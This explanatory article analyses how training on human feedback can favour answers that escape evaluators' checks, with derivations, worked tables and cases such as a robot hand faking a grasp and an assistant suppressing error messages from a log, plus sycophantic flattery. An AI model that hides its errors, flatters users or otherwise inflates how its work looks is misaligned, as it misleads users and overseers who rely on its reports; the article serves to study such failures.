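# How training on human feedback can favour answers that escape scrutiny, without anyone intending it

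## What is training on human feedback, and what does it mean to deflect scrutiny?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts an AI model to produce more of what people rate highly. Developers of chat assistants adopted it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick which of two answers they like better. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Its weakness is that people can only rate what they notice. A feature of an answer deflects scrutiny if it makes people check the answer less, or makes their checks find fewer mistakes. Bad answers with such a feature gain approval, and training then makes the feature more common.

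Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their savings fell by 40 per cent last year and rose by 50 per cent this year, and asks whether they are ahead. One answer reads: "Yes, by 10 per cent, since 50 minus 40 is 10." Another reads: "You clearly keep a close eye on your money, and it has paid off. You are definitely ahead, by exactly 10 per cent, because a 50 per cent gain more than covers a 40 per cent loss." Both are wrong, because £100 falls to £60 and then rises only to £90. An evaluator with three minutes to judge the answers will reject both if they do the sum. But if they are unsure whether to do it, the compliment and the word "definitely" may persuade them to skip it.

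### From comparisons to a trained model

Training on human feedback starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because it has learned to imitate answers that people wrote. Developers then collect human preferences, train a reward model on them, and optimise the language model against that reward model (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Researchers call the language model being optimised the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers.

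To collect preferences, developers show an evaluator a prompt with two answers and ask which is better. They ask for comparisons because people give these more consistently than absolute scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, reported this finding and scaled the method up to modern neural networks. It used about 900 comparisons, less than an hour of a person's time, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Lambert points out that a comparison counts as training data even if both answers are wrong, so an evaluator who misses the error in the savings question still supplies a usable label.

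The reward model is a second model, normally a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. It learns to predict which answer an evaluator would prefer. The usual link between its numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. In words, the probability that an evaluator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. In symbols, with *r* for the score:

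$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the collected choices as probable as possible. If evaluators pick the complimentary answer about the savings over the plain one in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting scores put it one point higher.

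The formula doesn't include how the evaluator reached the choice, so a choice made after three minutes of arithmetic gets the same label as one made at a glance. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. No particular score therefore marks an answer as acceptable. Christiano and colleagues made some allowance for careless evaluators by assuming a 10 per cent chance that a person responds at random. This helps with mistakes that fall evenly on both answers, but the fitting procedure cannot distinguish a mistake that regularly favours the more assured answer from a preference.

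In the last step the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. Left alone, this can drive the policy towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

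Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer from the policy π, and 𝔼 is an average over both. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. It is zero when the two agree and grows large when the policy often gives answers that the starting model would almost never have given. The tilt strength β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. (Many papers use β for the weight on the penalty, which is 1/β in this notation.) The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it applies to improvements and tricks alike.

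### Three rewards and the gaps between them

The word "reward" can hide a good deal. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three things it might refer to:

- The **true reward** is whether the answer is in fact good. Establishing it typically takes experts without a time limit, which makes it too expensive to use throughout training.
- The **human reward** is whether an evaluator, with limited time and the usual mental shortcuts, judges the answer good.
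- The **training reward** is the score that training maximises, in most cases the output of the reward model.

The policy is trained only on the training reward, which can differ from the human reward because the reward model imperfectly copies the judgments of the people it learned from. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare fragments of text because these raise the score, and Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model that scored well on an automatic word-overlap measure while producing barely readable summaries. Anyone who reads such output can see that something is wrong and discard it.

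The gap between the true reward and the human reward is harder to deal with, because the people who would have to notice it are the ones whose judgement has failed. A better reward model does not help, because even a perfect copy of the evaluators' judgement would reproduce their errors. Wen and colleagues therefore expect that some tricks a policy learns for exploiting the reward model may also work on people, even if no live evaluator ever scored its answers. They also think exploiting human evaluators is harder for a policy than exploiting the reward model alone, because the trick has to generalise beyond the score that training supplies.

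### Who does the judging

The paid annotators in the early experiments judged quickly. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study read a description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and took three to five seconds on average to compare them. Annotators who compare chatbot answers have much more detailed instructions and much more to read. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, which is a financial reason not to let annotators spend long on each comparison.

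Users of a product judge answers by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or by choosing between two answers shown side by side, and nobody pays them to check anything. Depending on the product, the company may train on these clicks or only use them to compare models. The user has usually written the prompt too, so an answer that compliments its writer flatters the person judging it. Lambert describes as an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers, given this risk of flattery. Users do have the advantage of knowing their own circumstances, and they may later discover that the advice failed, though often after they have clicked. They may also see little of the work behind an answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT users who rate an answer without seeing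 the web pages that the model consulted.

The grader is increasingly another model, and a frontier model's preference costs less than a cent. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how far training has moved from the recipe of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. In that recipe, the reward came from a reward model fitted to human comparisons. By 2025 reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics, had become central, and in 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and merging them into one. For tasks without an automatic check, developers have turned to rubrics, written criteria that a grader model applies to each answer. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), from Meta, describes how the use of rubrics has spread from evaluating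 finished models to supplying the reward in training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on four Chinese model families, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but cautions that developers often document these practices only in part.

People still supply some of the judgements. In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert writes that cheaper alternatives have not completely replaced human data, that many in the industry see such data as a competitive advantage, and that the exact balance in the latest models is unknown. Some of the research Lambert reviews finds it best to send the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to models. Companies' disclosures do not show the proportions. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data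 from reinforcement learning, a phrase that covers preferences from both people and models, and Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as post-trained towards the values in a written constitution. People probably supply a smaller share of the judgements now than in 2022, but outsiders cannot estimate well how much smaller.

Model graders can also miss things. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but low in bias, while model labels are the reverse, and a strong optimiser can exploit a consistent bias. Shan and Shao describe policies whose answers repeat a rubric's wording, such as a claim to have ensured safety, without the reasoning the rubric calls for. They present this as their own synthesis of the literature, so it is better evidence that the failure is possible than that it is common.

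### Scrutiny and how it fails

Scrutiny is the checking that an evaluator does before judging. Two numbers describe it: the share *c* of answers that the evaluator checks, and the probability *d* that a check finds an error when there is one. If the evaluator approves every answer in which they have found no error, the false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that they approve, is

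$$1 - c \times d$$

Suppose an evaluator checks 80 per cent of answers and catches half of the errors in those they check. They will approve 60 per cent of wrong answers. If a flattering tone leads them to check only 40 per cent, this false positive rate rises to 80 per cent. It also rises to 80 per cent if they check as many answers as before but more tangled writing means they catch only a quarter of the errors. This calculation is too simple, because real evaluators also reject some answers on a hunch. But it shows that a researcher who sees more false positives needs a record of what the evaluators did to tell whether they checked less or checked as much and found less.

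If the compliment in the savings answer works, it would do so by lowering *c*. Lang and colleagues construct a case that lowers *d*. An assistant installs software for a user who sees only a log, and the assistant can redirect error messages so that they never appear in the log. A user who finds no error message has to guess what happened. If the user guesses optimistically, training favours hiding the errors, however closely the user reads the log. In another version, the assistant overwhelms the user with verbose output.

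Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy leads evaluators to overestimate its performance more than the truly best policy would. They contrast this with *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up some real performance to make a good impression, for example by spending effort showing evaluators that its work succeeded. They prove, under simplifying assumptions about what evaluators see and believe, that a policy that looks optimal to evaluators but isn't must show at least one of the two. Only deceptive inflation fits the idea of deflecting scrutiny, because overjustification, though it wastes effort, corrects an unduly low opinion of the work.

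Evaluators can sometimes check less without much harm. If a model sounds confident only when it is very likely to be right, an evaluator who doesn't check its confident answers will miss few errors. A confident tone deflects scrutiny when the answers aren't accurate enough to justify it.

### Reward hacking and sycophancy

Reward hacking means raising the training reward without raising the true reward. Much of it doesn't involve scrutiny. In a well-known case that Wen and colleagues cite, a boat in a video game collected points by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly, with no human judgement involved. Deflecting scrutiny becomes reward hacking when an answer earns extra reward because evaluators check it less. Deflection can also occur without any gain in reward. For example, a rambling proof may hide its mistakes well and still lose every comparison because evaluators dislike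 reading it.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising the user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. A compliment that discourages the user from checking an answer is sycophantic and also deflects scrutiny. But a user may see that the praise is empty and click thumbs-up because it was pleasant to read, in which case the approval doesn't result from a missed check. Hiding error messages deflects scrutiny without flattering anyone. The distinction matters because more time and better tools for checking should help against deflection but may do little about an evaluator who simply enjoys praise.

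### Two senses of "without intent"

A model can deflect scrutiny without its developer intending it, if the developer neither designed the behaviour nor set up the training to produce it. Wen and colleagues use "unintended" in this sense, to separate behaviour that emerges from ordinary training from behaviour that researchers induce on purpose through prompts, data or flawed rewards. The behaviour can also be unintended by the model, if the model has no plan to mislead anyone and has merely acquired a habit that was rewarded in the past. Either can be true without the other. A company might deliberately tune an assistant to flatter while the assistant plans nothing, and a model might in principle scheme against a developer who wanted only honest answers. Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation by what evaluators believe compared with what is true, without reference to the model's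 intentions, so finding out whether a model plans requires separate tests.

An early case of behaviour that was probably unintended in both senses involved a simulated robot hand that developers wanted to grasp an object. Evaluators judged its attempts on video. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an OpenAI post that accompanied research by Christiano and colleagues, reports that the robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The agents in this work began by acting at random, and there is little reason to think this one had any notion of a camera or a viewer. Presumably the hand happened to line up with the object at some point, evaluators preferred those clips, and training reinforced the behaviour. Watching more attentively would have helped the evaluators little, since the flat image gave them few clues to depth. OpenAI added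 thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge distances, which raises *d* and leaves *c* unchanged.

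## How can training strengthen a behaviour that nobody aimed at?

When training makes high-scoring answers more probable, any trait those answers tend to share also becomes more common, much as the robot hand came to block the camera. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the size of this increase. They study agreement with a user's mistaken belief, but the result holds for any measurable trait of an answer, including one that makes evaluators check less.

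### How much a trait changes

Training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single prompt, if the policy can give any probability to any answer, exactly one policy achieves the maximum:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[e^{\beta r(y)}\big]$$

Each answer has its starting probability multiplied by a weight, $e^{\beta r}$, that grows with its score. Dividing by the average weight *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that no other policy does better, substitute this definition into the training objective, which then becomes

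$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta\big)$$

*Z* doesn't depend on the policy π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π_β and positive otherwise.

Now let *g* be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for an answer without it, and write *w* for the weight $e^{\beta r}$. The trait's frequency is the average of *g*. After optimisation this is the weighted average E[*gw*]/E[*w*], with both expectations taken under the starting policy. Subtracting the starting frequency gives

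$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[gw]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[g] \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[gw] - \mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[w]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

Training makes a trait more common exactly when answers that have it tend to carry more weight in training than answers that lack it. This is true whatever the reason for the extra weight, and whether or not anyone wanted the reward to favour the trait.

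For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance takes a simpler form. Let *p* be the starting share of answers with the trait, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the average weights of answers with and without it. Then the share changes by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}, \qquad Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$$

Put another way, optimisation multiplies the odds of the trait (the share of answers with it divided by the share without it) by *m*₁/*m*₀. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is zero if every answer has the trait or none does, since there is then no variation for training to act on. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues infer that if the starting model gives high probability to the correct answer whatever the user believes, it produces few answers agreeing with a user's mistake for training to amplify.

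When β is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to 1 + β*r*, and the change is approximately

$$\beta\, p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0\big)$$

where the barred terms are the average scores with and without the trait. Under weak enough optimisation, then, a trait spreads if answers that have it score higher on average. It can lower the score of many individual answers and still spread.

Strong optimisation can make a trait rarer even when answers with it score higher on average, because the exponential gives a few very high scores most of the weight. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every answer with the trait scores 1, while answers without it nearly always score 0 but occasionally score much higher. Suppose half of all answers have the trait, and one in a hundred of the others scores 3. Answers with the trait then average 1, against 0.03 for the others. At β = 1 the trait's share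 rises from 50 to about 70 per cent, but at β = 3 it is only about 20 per cent. Flattery can likewise become common despite scoring badly on average, if a few flattering answers score extremely well.

Developers can also apply a reward model without further training, by drawing *N* answers from the policy and returning the one with the highest score. This is best-of-*N* sampling. Let *U*(*y*) be the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than *y*. A drawn answer wins if the other *N* − 1 all score no higher, which has probability *U*^(*N*−1), so the share of a trait changes by

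$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

Here *N* plays the role of β. The formula assumes that no two answers tie for first place, but it doesn't require a perfect optimiser. It depends only on the ranking of answers, so a tiny advantage in score has the same effect as a large one if it produces the same ranking.

### The same equation in evolutionary biology

The covariance formula has the form of the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in the 1970s. As Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, sets it out, the change in the average of some character *z* between parents and offspring is

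$$\Delta \mathbb{E}[z] = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]$$

Here *w* is a parent's fitness, its contribution to the next generation relative to the average, and Δ*z* is the difference between a parent and its offspring. The covariance defines selection. The other term, transmission, covers changes that arise because offspring differ from their parents. In training, answers take the place of parents, and fitness is $e^{\beta r}/Z$, which averages one, as relative fitness must. An answer that becomes more probable is still the same answer, so the transmission term is zero and only the covariance remains.

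Gardner also writes the selection term as the variance of the character multiplied by the slope of fitness against it. This expresses Darwin's argument that selection requires variation and a link between that variation and fitness. The approximation for weak training has the same two parts, neither of which involves a purpose. The variance of a yes-or-no trait is *p*(1 − *p*), and the gap in average score gives the slope.

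Gardner stresses that the Price equation is an identity and yields no predictions by itself. The resemblance is therefore not evidence about what language models do. The prediction comes from the further claim that training makes fitness equal to $e^{\beta r}/Z$, which could be wrong. But the parallel with evolution extends beyond this formula, since Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives natural selection and the usual algorithms for training neural networks as special cases of a single law. That law includes terms for momentum and random noise, so a trait may also increase for reasons unrelated to its reward.

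Farmers have unintentionally selected for weeds that resemble crops. According to McElroy's *Vavilovian Mimicry*, crop mimicry requires a model (the crop), a mimic (the weed), and an operator that tells them apart, which may be a person, an animal or a machine. Barnyard grass in Asian rice paddies is an example. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* reports genomic evidence that continuous hand weeding helped the grass as it spread from the Yangtze region about 1,000 years ago. Farmers pulled up the weeds that stood out, and those that looked like rice survived to set seed. No farmer wanted weeds that were harder to find, and the grass had no intentions. Resemblance presumably helped weeds more when farmers weeded carefully, since careless farmers would have left obvious weeds standing too. Some weeds under this kind of selection became useful crops, including rye and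 oats. Training that selects for approval may likewise produce answers that deserve it.

### From evaluators' choices to a gap in scores

Optimisation can only amplify an existing gap in scores, so the gap must come from the reward model and, in turn, from the comparisons used to train it. Shapira and colleagues trace it to mixed pairs, in which one answer has the trait and the other lacks it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of the preference (the logarithm of the probability that one answer wins divided by the probability that it loses). If the model fits the evaluators' choices and there are enough of those choices, the gap in average score is therefore the average log-odds, over mixed pairs, that the answer with the trait wins. The gap is zero if evaluators choose at random on every mixed pair and positive if they lean towards the trait.

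Collecting more comparisons reduces the effect of independent errors, but it does not remove a systematic bias like this one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) finds that such a bias can persist, enter the reward model and change how likely different answers are.

Even so, a trait can win most of its comparisons and still lose ground in training. For example, nine in ten flattering answers might beat a plain answer 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth is so cloying that it wins only 2 per cent of the time. Flattery then wins 54 per cent of comparisons. But the log-odds of winning are +0.4 for the nine and −3.9 for the tenth, which average just below zero, so weak optimisation would make flattery slightly rarer. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the majority of wins. They also show that the average log-odds can mislead when no set of scores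 fits the evaluators' choices. In an example with four answers, the average log-odds favour the trait by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores disfavour it by 0.07. The reward model's scores are therefore a better guide to what training will strengthen than the evaluators' win rates, which may point the other way.

Evaluators might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the second cause makes sycophancy worse when the evaluator also wrote the prompt, since the belief in the prompt is then their own.

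One experiment tested how often reward models favour agreement. Its prompts took factual questions from a published set and added a user's mistaken belief. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and says they think so but aren't sure. In other prompts, the user challenges an answer the model has already given. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This proportion was similar across the models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On most prompts, then, the reward favoured correction, so training should have reduced sycophancy there.

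Next they split the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-*N* sampling to a different model, which had no instruction to agree or disagree. As *N* grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. The theory predicts this result, but it is not a demanding test, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. It does show that a gap measured on answers written under instruction carries over to another model's ordinary answers. Shapira and colleagues also compared an 8-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning with PPO, a widely used algorithm, and found more sycophancy afterwards. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and they report the rates for all prompts together, so it doesn't show whether the gap predicts which prompts get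 worse.

The measured gap may partly reflect style. The instructions to agree and to correct probably produced different tones as well as different content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth. Deployed reward models are also often much larger than the ones they used. The experiment supports the claim that such gaps are common in small public reward models, but it doesn't establish how common they are in commercial ones, or that evaluators were checking less.

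### When deflection pays and when being right pays

A made-up example applies the formula to scrutiny. Suppose 30 per cent of a policy's answers are wrong, and checking a wrong answer reveals the error 75 per cent of the time. Evaluators approve every answer in which they find no error. An assured tone appears in 20 per cent of answers and is equally common in right and wrong answers. It lowers the chance of a check from 80 to 40 per cent.

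| | Chance of a check | Wrong answers approved | All answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trait | 80% | 1 − 0.80 × 0.75 = 40% | 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 82% |
| With the trait | 40% | 1 − 0.40 × 0.75 = 70% | 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 91% |

If a reward model can detect the trait but cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the best it can do is score each answer by the average approval of its type, which is 0.91 with the trait and 0.82 without it. The difference of 0.09 multiplies the odds of the trait by $e^{0.09\beta}$. The odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. At β = 10 they are 0.25 × 2.46 = 0.61, so 38 per cent of answers have the trait. At β = 30 they are 0.25 × 14.9 = 3.7, and the share is 79 per cent.

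A better reward model might recognise correct answers and score them 1, while scoring wrong answers by how often evaluators approve them, which is 0.4 without the trait and 0.7 with it. At β = 10, a wrong answer without the trait has $e^{-6}$, or about 0.0025, times the weight of a correct answer. A wrong answer with the trait has $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, times that weight. Before training, 70 per cent of answers are correct, 24 per cent are wrong without the trait and 6 per cent are wrong with it. Applying the weights to these shares reduces wrong answers to about 0.5 per cent of the total, but about 83 per cent of those have the trait.

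| | Start | Cannot recognise correctness, β = 10 | Cannot recognise correctness, β = 30 | Can recognise correctness, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Answers with the trait | 20% | 38% | 79% | 20% |
| Wrong answers with the trait | 20% | 38% | 79% | 83% |
| Wrong answers approved | 46% | 51% | 64% | 65% |
| All answers approved | 84% | 85% | 89% | 99.8% |

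With the reward model that cannot recognise correctness, strong optimisation raises approval from 84 to 89 per cent while accuracy stays at 70 per cent. A developer who looked only at approval would conclude that the model had improved. With the reward model that can recognise correctness, the model does improve greatly, yet the false positive rate rises from 46 to 65 per cent because the remaining errors are mostly ones evaluators tend to miss. The false positive rate can therefore rise even when far fewer errors reach anyone, so it has to be read together with the number of errors. The trait's overall frequency could also mislead, because with this reward model it stays at about 20 per cent even though the trait has become typical of wrong answers.

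When the reward model cannot recognise correctness, the lead that drives the trait is the product of three numbers: the share of answers that are wrong (0.30), the chance that a check finds an error (0.75), and the reduction in checking (0.40). The pressure to avoid checks is therefore strongest when the policy errs often and checks are good at finding errors. If only 5 per cent of answers were wrong, the lead would fall to 0.015, and the trait would reach 28 per cent at β = 30 instead of 79 per cent. If checks never found errors, skipping them would not affect approval, so training would not select for discouraging them.

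In this example, correcting a wrong answer that lacks the deflecting trait raises its score by 0.6, while adding the trait raises it by only 0.3. But selection can only multiply answers that the policy already produces. If the policy gets a hard question right once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model that recognises correctness scores the answers, then at β = 10 correct answers rise to about 8 per cent of the total, while wrong answers with the trait make up about 77 per cent. Selection favours correct answers if the reward model can recognise them and the policy produces them often enough. On questions beyond the policy's ability, much of the available gain in reward comes from making errors harder to catch.

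The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the trait is independent of correctness. If assured answers were wrong only 10 per cent of the time, and other answers 35 per cent, the overall error rate would still be 30 per cent. But a reward model that detected only the tone would favour answers that were more often correct, and at β = 10 the error rate would fall to about 20 per cent. The formula reweights whole answers, so it keeps the tone and the accuracy together. A real model might learn to produce the tone without the accuracy, which would weaken the link between them.

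The effect of β depends on its product with the scale of the scores, so its value means little without that scale. Scores fitted to comparisons would have a different scale from approval rates. Suppose evaluators pick the answer they approve, and choose at random if they approve both or neither. The answer with the trait then wins 54.5 per cent of mixed comparisons, which gives a Bradley-Terry lead of 0.18. This is twice the lead in approval, so half the β has the same effect. Best-of-*N* sampling can favour the trait much more strongly. If only the trait affected the score, choosing from ten answers would return one with the trait 89 per cent of the time, however small its lead. In practice other features also affect scores, which weakens the effect of a small lead.

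### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In the example so far, an evaluator could find an error by looking for it. Lang and colleagues analyse evaluators who cannot see everything the policy did, and so have to guess. Call the full sequence of events *s* and what the evaluator sees of it *o*. Seeing *o*, the evaluator believes that each possible sequence happened with some probability. Each sequence has a true return *G*(*s*), the total reward for everything that happened. The return as it appears to the evaluator, *G*_obs(*s*), is the average of the true returns over the sequences that the evaluator thinks may have happened:

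$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

Here *B*(*s*′ | *o*) is the evaluator's belief that *s*′ happened, given *o*. If evaluators compare sequences by their apparent returns, a reward model fitted to their choices recovers *G*_obs rather than *G*. A policy has an average true return *J* and an average apparent return *J*_obs, and training maximises *J*_obs.

The difference between appearance and truth can go either way. The overestimation error *E*⁺ of a sequence is *G*_obs − *G* when that is positive, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error *E*⁻ is *G* − *G*_obs when that is positive, and zero otherwise. With these quantities, Lang and colleagues give exact definitions of two failures:

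- A policy shows **deceptive inflation**, relative to a reference policy, if its average overestimation error and its apparent return *J*_obs are both higher.
- A policy shows **overjustification** if its average underestimation error and its true return *J* are both lower.

These definitions imply that at least one of the two must occur. The reference policy is optimal but doesn't look optimal, and the policy compared with it looks optimal but isn't. For any policy, *J*_obs − *J* equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The policy that looks optimal has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J* than the reference, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation together with a higher *J*_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower *J* is overjustification.

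The theorem requires that the same events always produce the same observations. Its link to training also requires unlimited comparisons, and evaluators who choose between apparent returns according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The evaluators' beliefs don't have to be sensible. Not every overestimated policy is a product of deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues give an example of a truly optimal policy that still looks better than it is.

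Their example of a hidden installation error illustrates the theorem. An assistant has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics cards. The attempt succeeds half the time, bringing the total to 11. If it fails, the total is −4 if the error is logged and −5 if the assistant has suppressed the error message, because the user dislikes hidden failures. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the user thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure (−5) and that it stopped after the driver (1), so the log appears to be worth −2 on average.

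| Policy after installing the driver | True return *J* | Apparent return *J*_obs | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The best policy is to install and log errors, but training selects the policy that hides errors because it has the highest apparent return. Relative to the best policy, it shows deceptive inflation, with 1.5 points of overestimation. The user already suspects a cover-up half the time, but hiding errors keeps its advantage until a silent log looks worse to the user than an open failure, which scores −4. With these rewards, the user must be more than five-sixths (83 per cent) sure that silence means a hidden failure.

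More suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after the driver. Stopping leaves a log that doesn't mention the installation, and a user who is 90 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure values that log at −4.4. If the assistant instead attempts the installation and logs the likely failure, the average return is −2.5, which the user judges accurately. Training therefore favours the attempt, and the true return falls from 1 to −2.5. This is an example of overjustification, because the assistant makes a bad but visible attempt to avoid the appearance of a cover-up.

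A policy can also exploit a silent log by not attempting the task. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the default settings record failures but not successes, so a silent log can mean that the installation worked. If a user who sees a silent log is 90 per cent confident that it did, training selects a policy that never attempts the installation.

Lang and colleagues simulated these cases with an artificial evaluator. For the hidden errors, the switch between policies came exactly where the algebra predicted. In the example with silent successes, the results differed from the prediction at four parameter settings. The simulations confirm the calculations, but how real users interpret a silent log still has to be tested.

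Lang and colleagues' theorem compares the policies that look best with those that are best. It doesn't depend on the starting policy, so it applies even if that policy would almost never suppress an error. The covariance formula does include the starting policy, and implies that a trick the policy hardly ever produces will take strong optimisation to become common. Together, the two results suggest looking for behaviour that raises apparent returns and that the policy already produces occasionally.

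### Testing the assumptions

Both analyses hold the reward fixed while the policy changes. Developers can instead collect new comparisons on the partly trained policy's answers and refit the reward model. This corrects scores that were wrong only because the new answers were unfamiliar. It doesn't help if evaluators still check confident-sounding answers less, because the new comparisons will have the same bias. In the example where the reward model cannot detect whether an answer is correct, three rounds at β = 10, each starting from the previous round's policy, raise the trait's share from 20 per cent to 38, then 60, then 79. A single round at β = 30 has the same effect.

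The exponential formula also describes a perfect optimiser, while real training takes many small steps with a limited network. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) uses a model that mixes several fixed policies to show how much the method of taking those steps can matter. Under natural-gradient training, each policy's share follows the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, growing in proportion to how far the policy's reward exceeds the average. Its solution is again an exponential reweighting, with training time in the role of β. Ordinary gradient training also concentrates on the policies with the highest reward, but it does not preserve the ratios between equally good policies.

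Under the exponential formula, if a deceptive answer and a correct one earn the same score, neither becomes more likely relative to the other. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies training against a fixed automatic checker that passes some bad answers, and derives conditions under which the updates favour answers that exploit the checker over correct answers with equal reward. Real training can therefore strengthen a behaviour more than its score alone suggests, but it may also strengthen it less if the network cannot easily learn the trait or the developers stop early. The formula predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size, and even the direction can change under strong optimisation.

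Evaluators' preferences can change too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which priming people's beliefs about what an agent could do produced a statistically significant change in their preferences. If evaluators in the worked example learned to distrust the assured tone and checked every answer that had it, they would approve only 25 per cent of the wrong ones. Overall approval of assured answers would drop from 91 to 77.5 per cent, below the 82 per cent for other answers, and training would begin to remove the tone. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaves would not be misled on average, and apparent and true returns would coincide. They call this case unrealistic, and a follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), explores building a model of the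 evaluator's beliefs into training instead.

Evaluators can learn this way only if they find out about the errors they missed. Users sometimes do, but an annotator who compares two answers and moves on usually won't. An evaluator who skips a check also misses the evidence that it was needed. The reward model adds a delay, because it keeps scoring answers according to the old comparisons until someone collects new ones and retrains it.

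## Which features of an answer win approval or reduce checking?

In the worked example, an assured tone halved the chance of a check, but that number was made up, and few studies have tried to measure a real one. More often, researchers have shown that evaluators prefer answers with some feature, or misjudge whether such answers are correct. Neither result shows that the feature makes evaluators check less. A reader may enjoy a compliment about their savings and still do the sum. Another may start the sum, get confused by a fluent explanation and accept the wrong answer. A third may skip the sum when the answer happens to be right, which does no harm.

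Training responds only to which answer evaluators prefer, but a feature helps an answer escape scrutiny only if it lowers how often evaluators check (*c*) or how often their checks find an error (*d*).

### Confident tone

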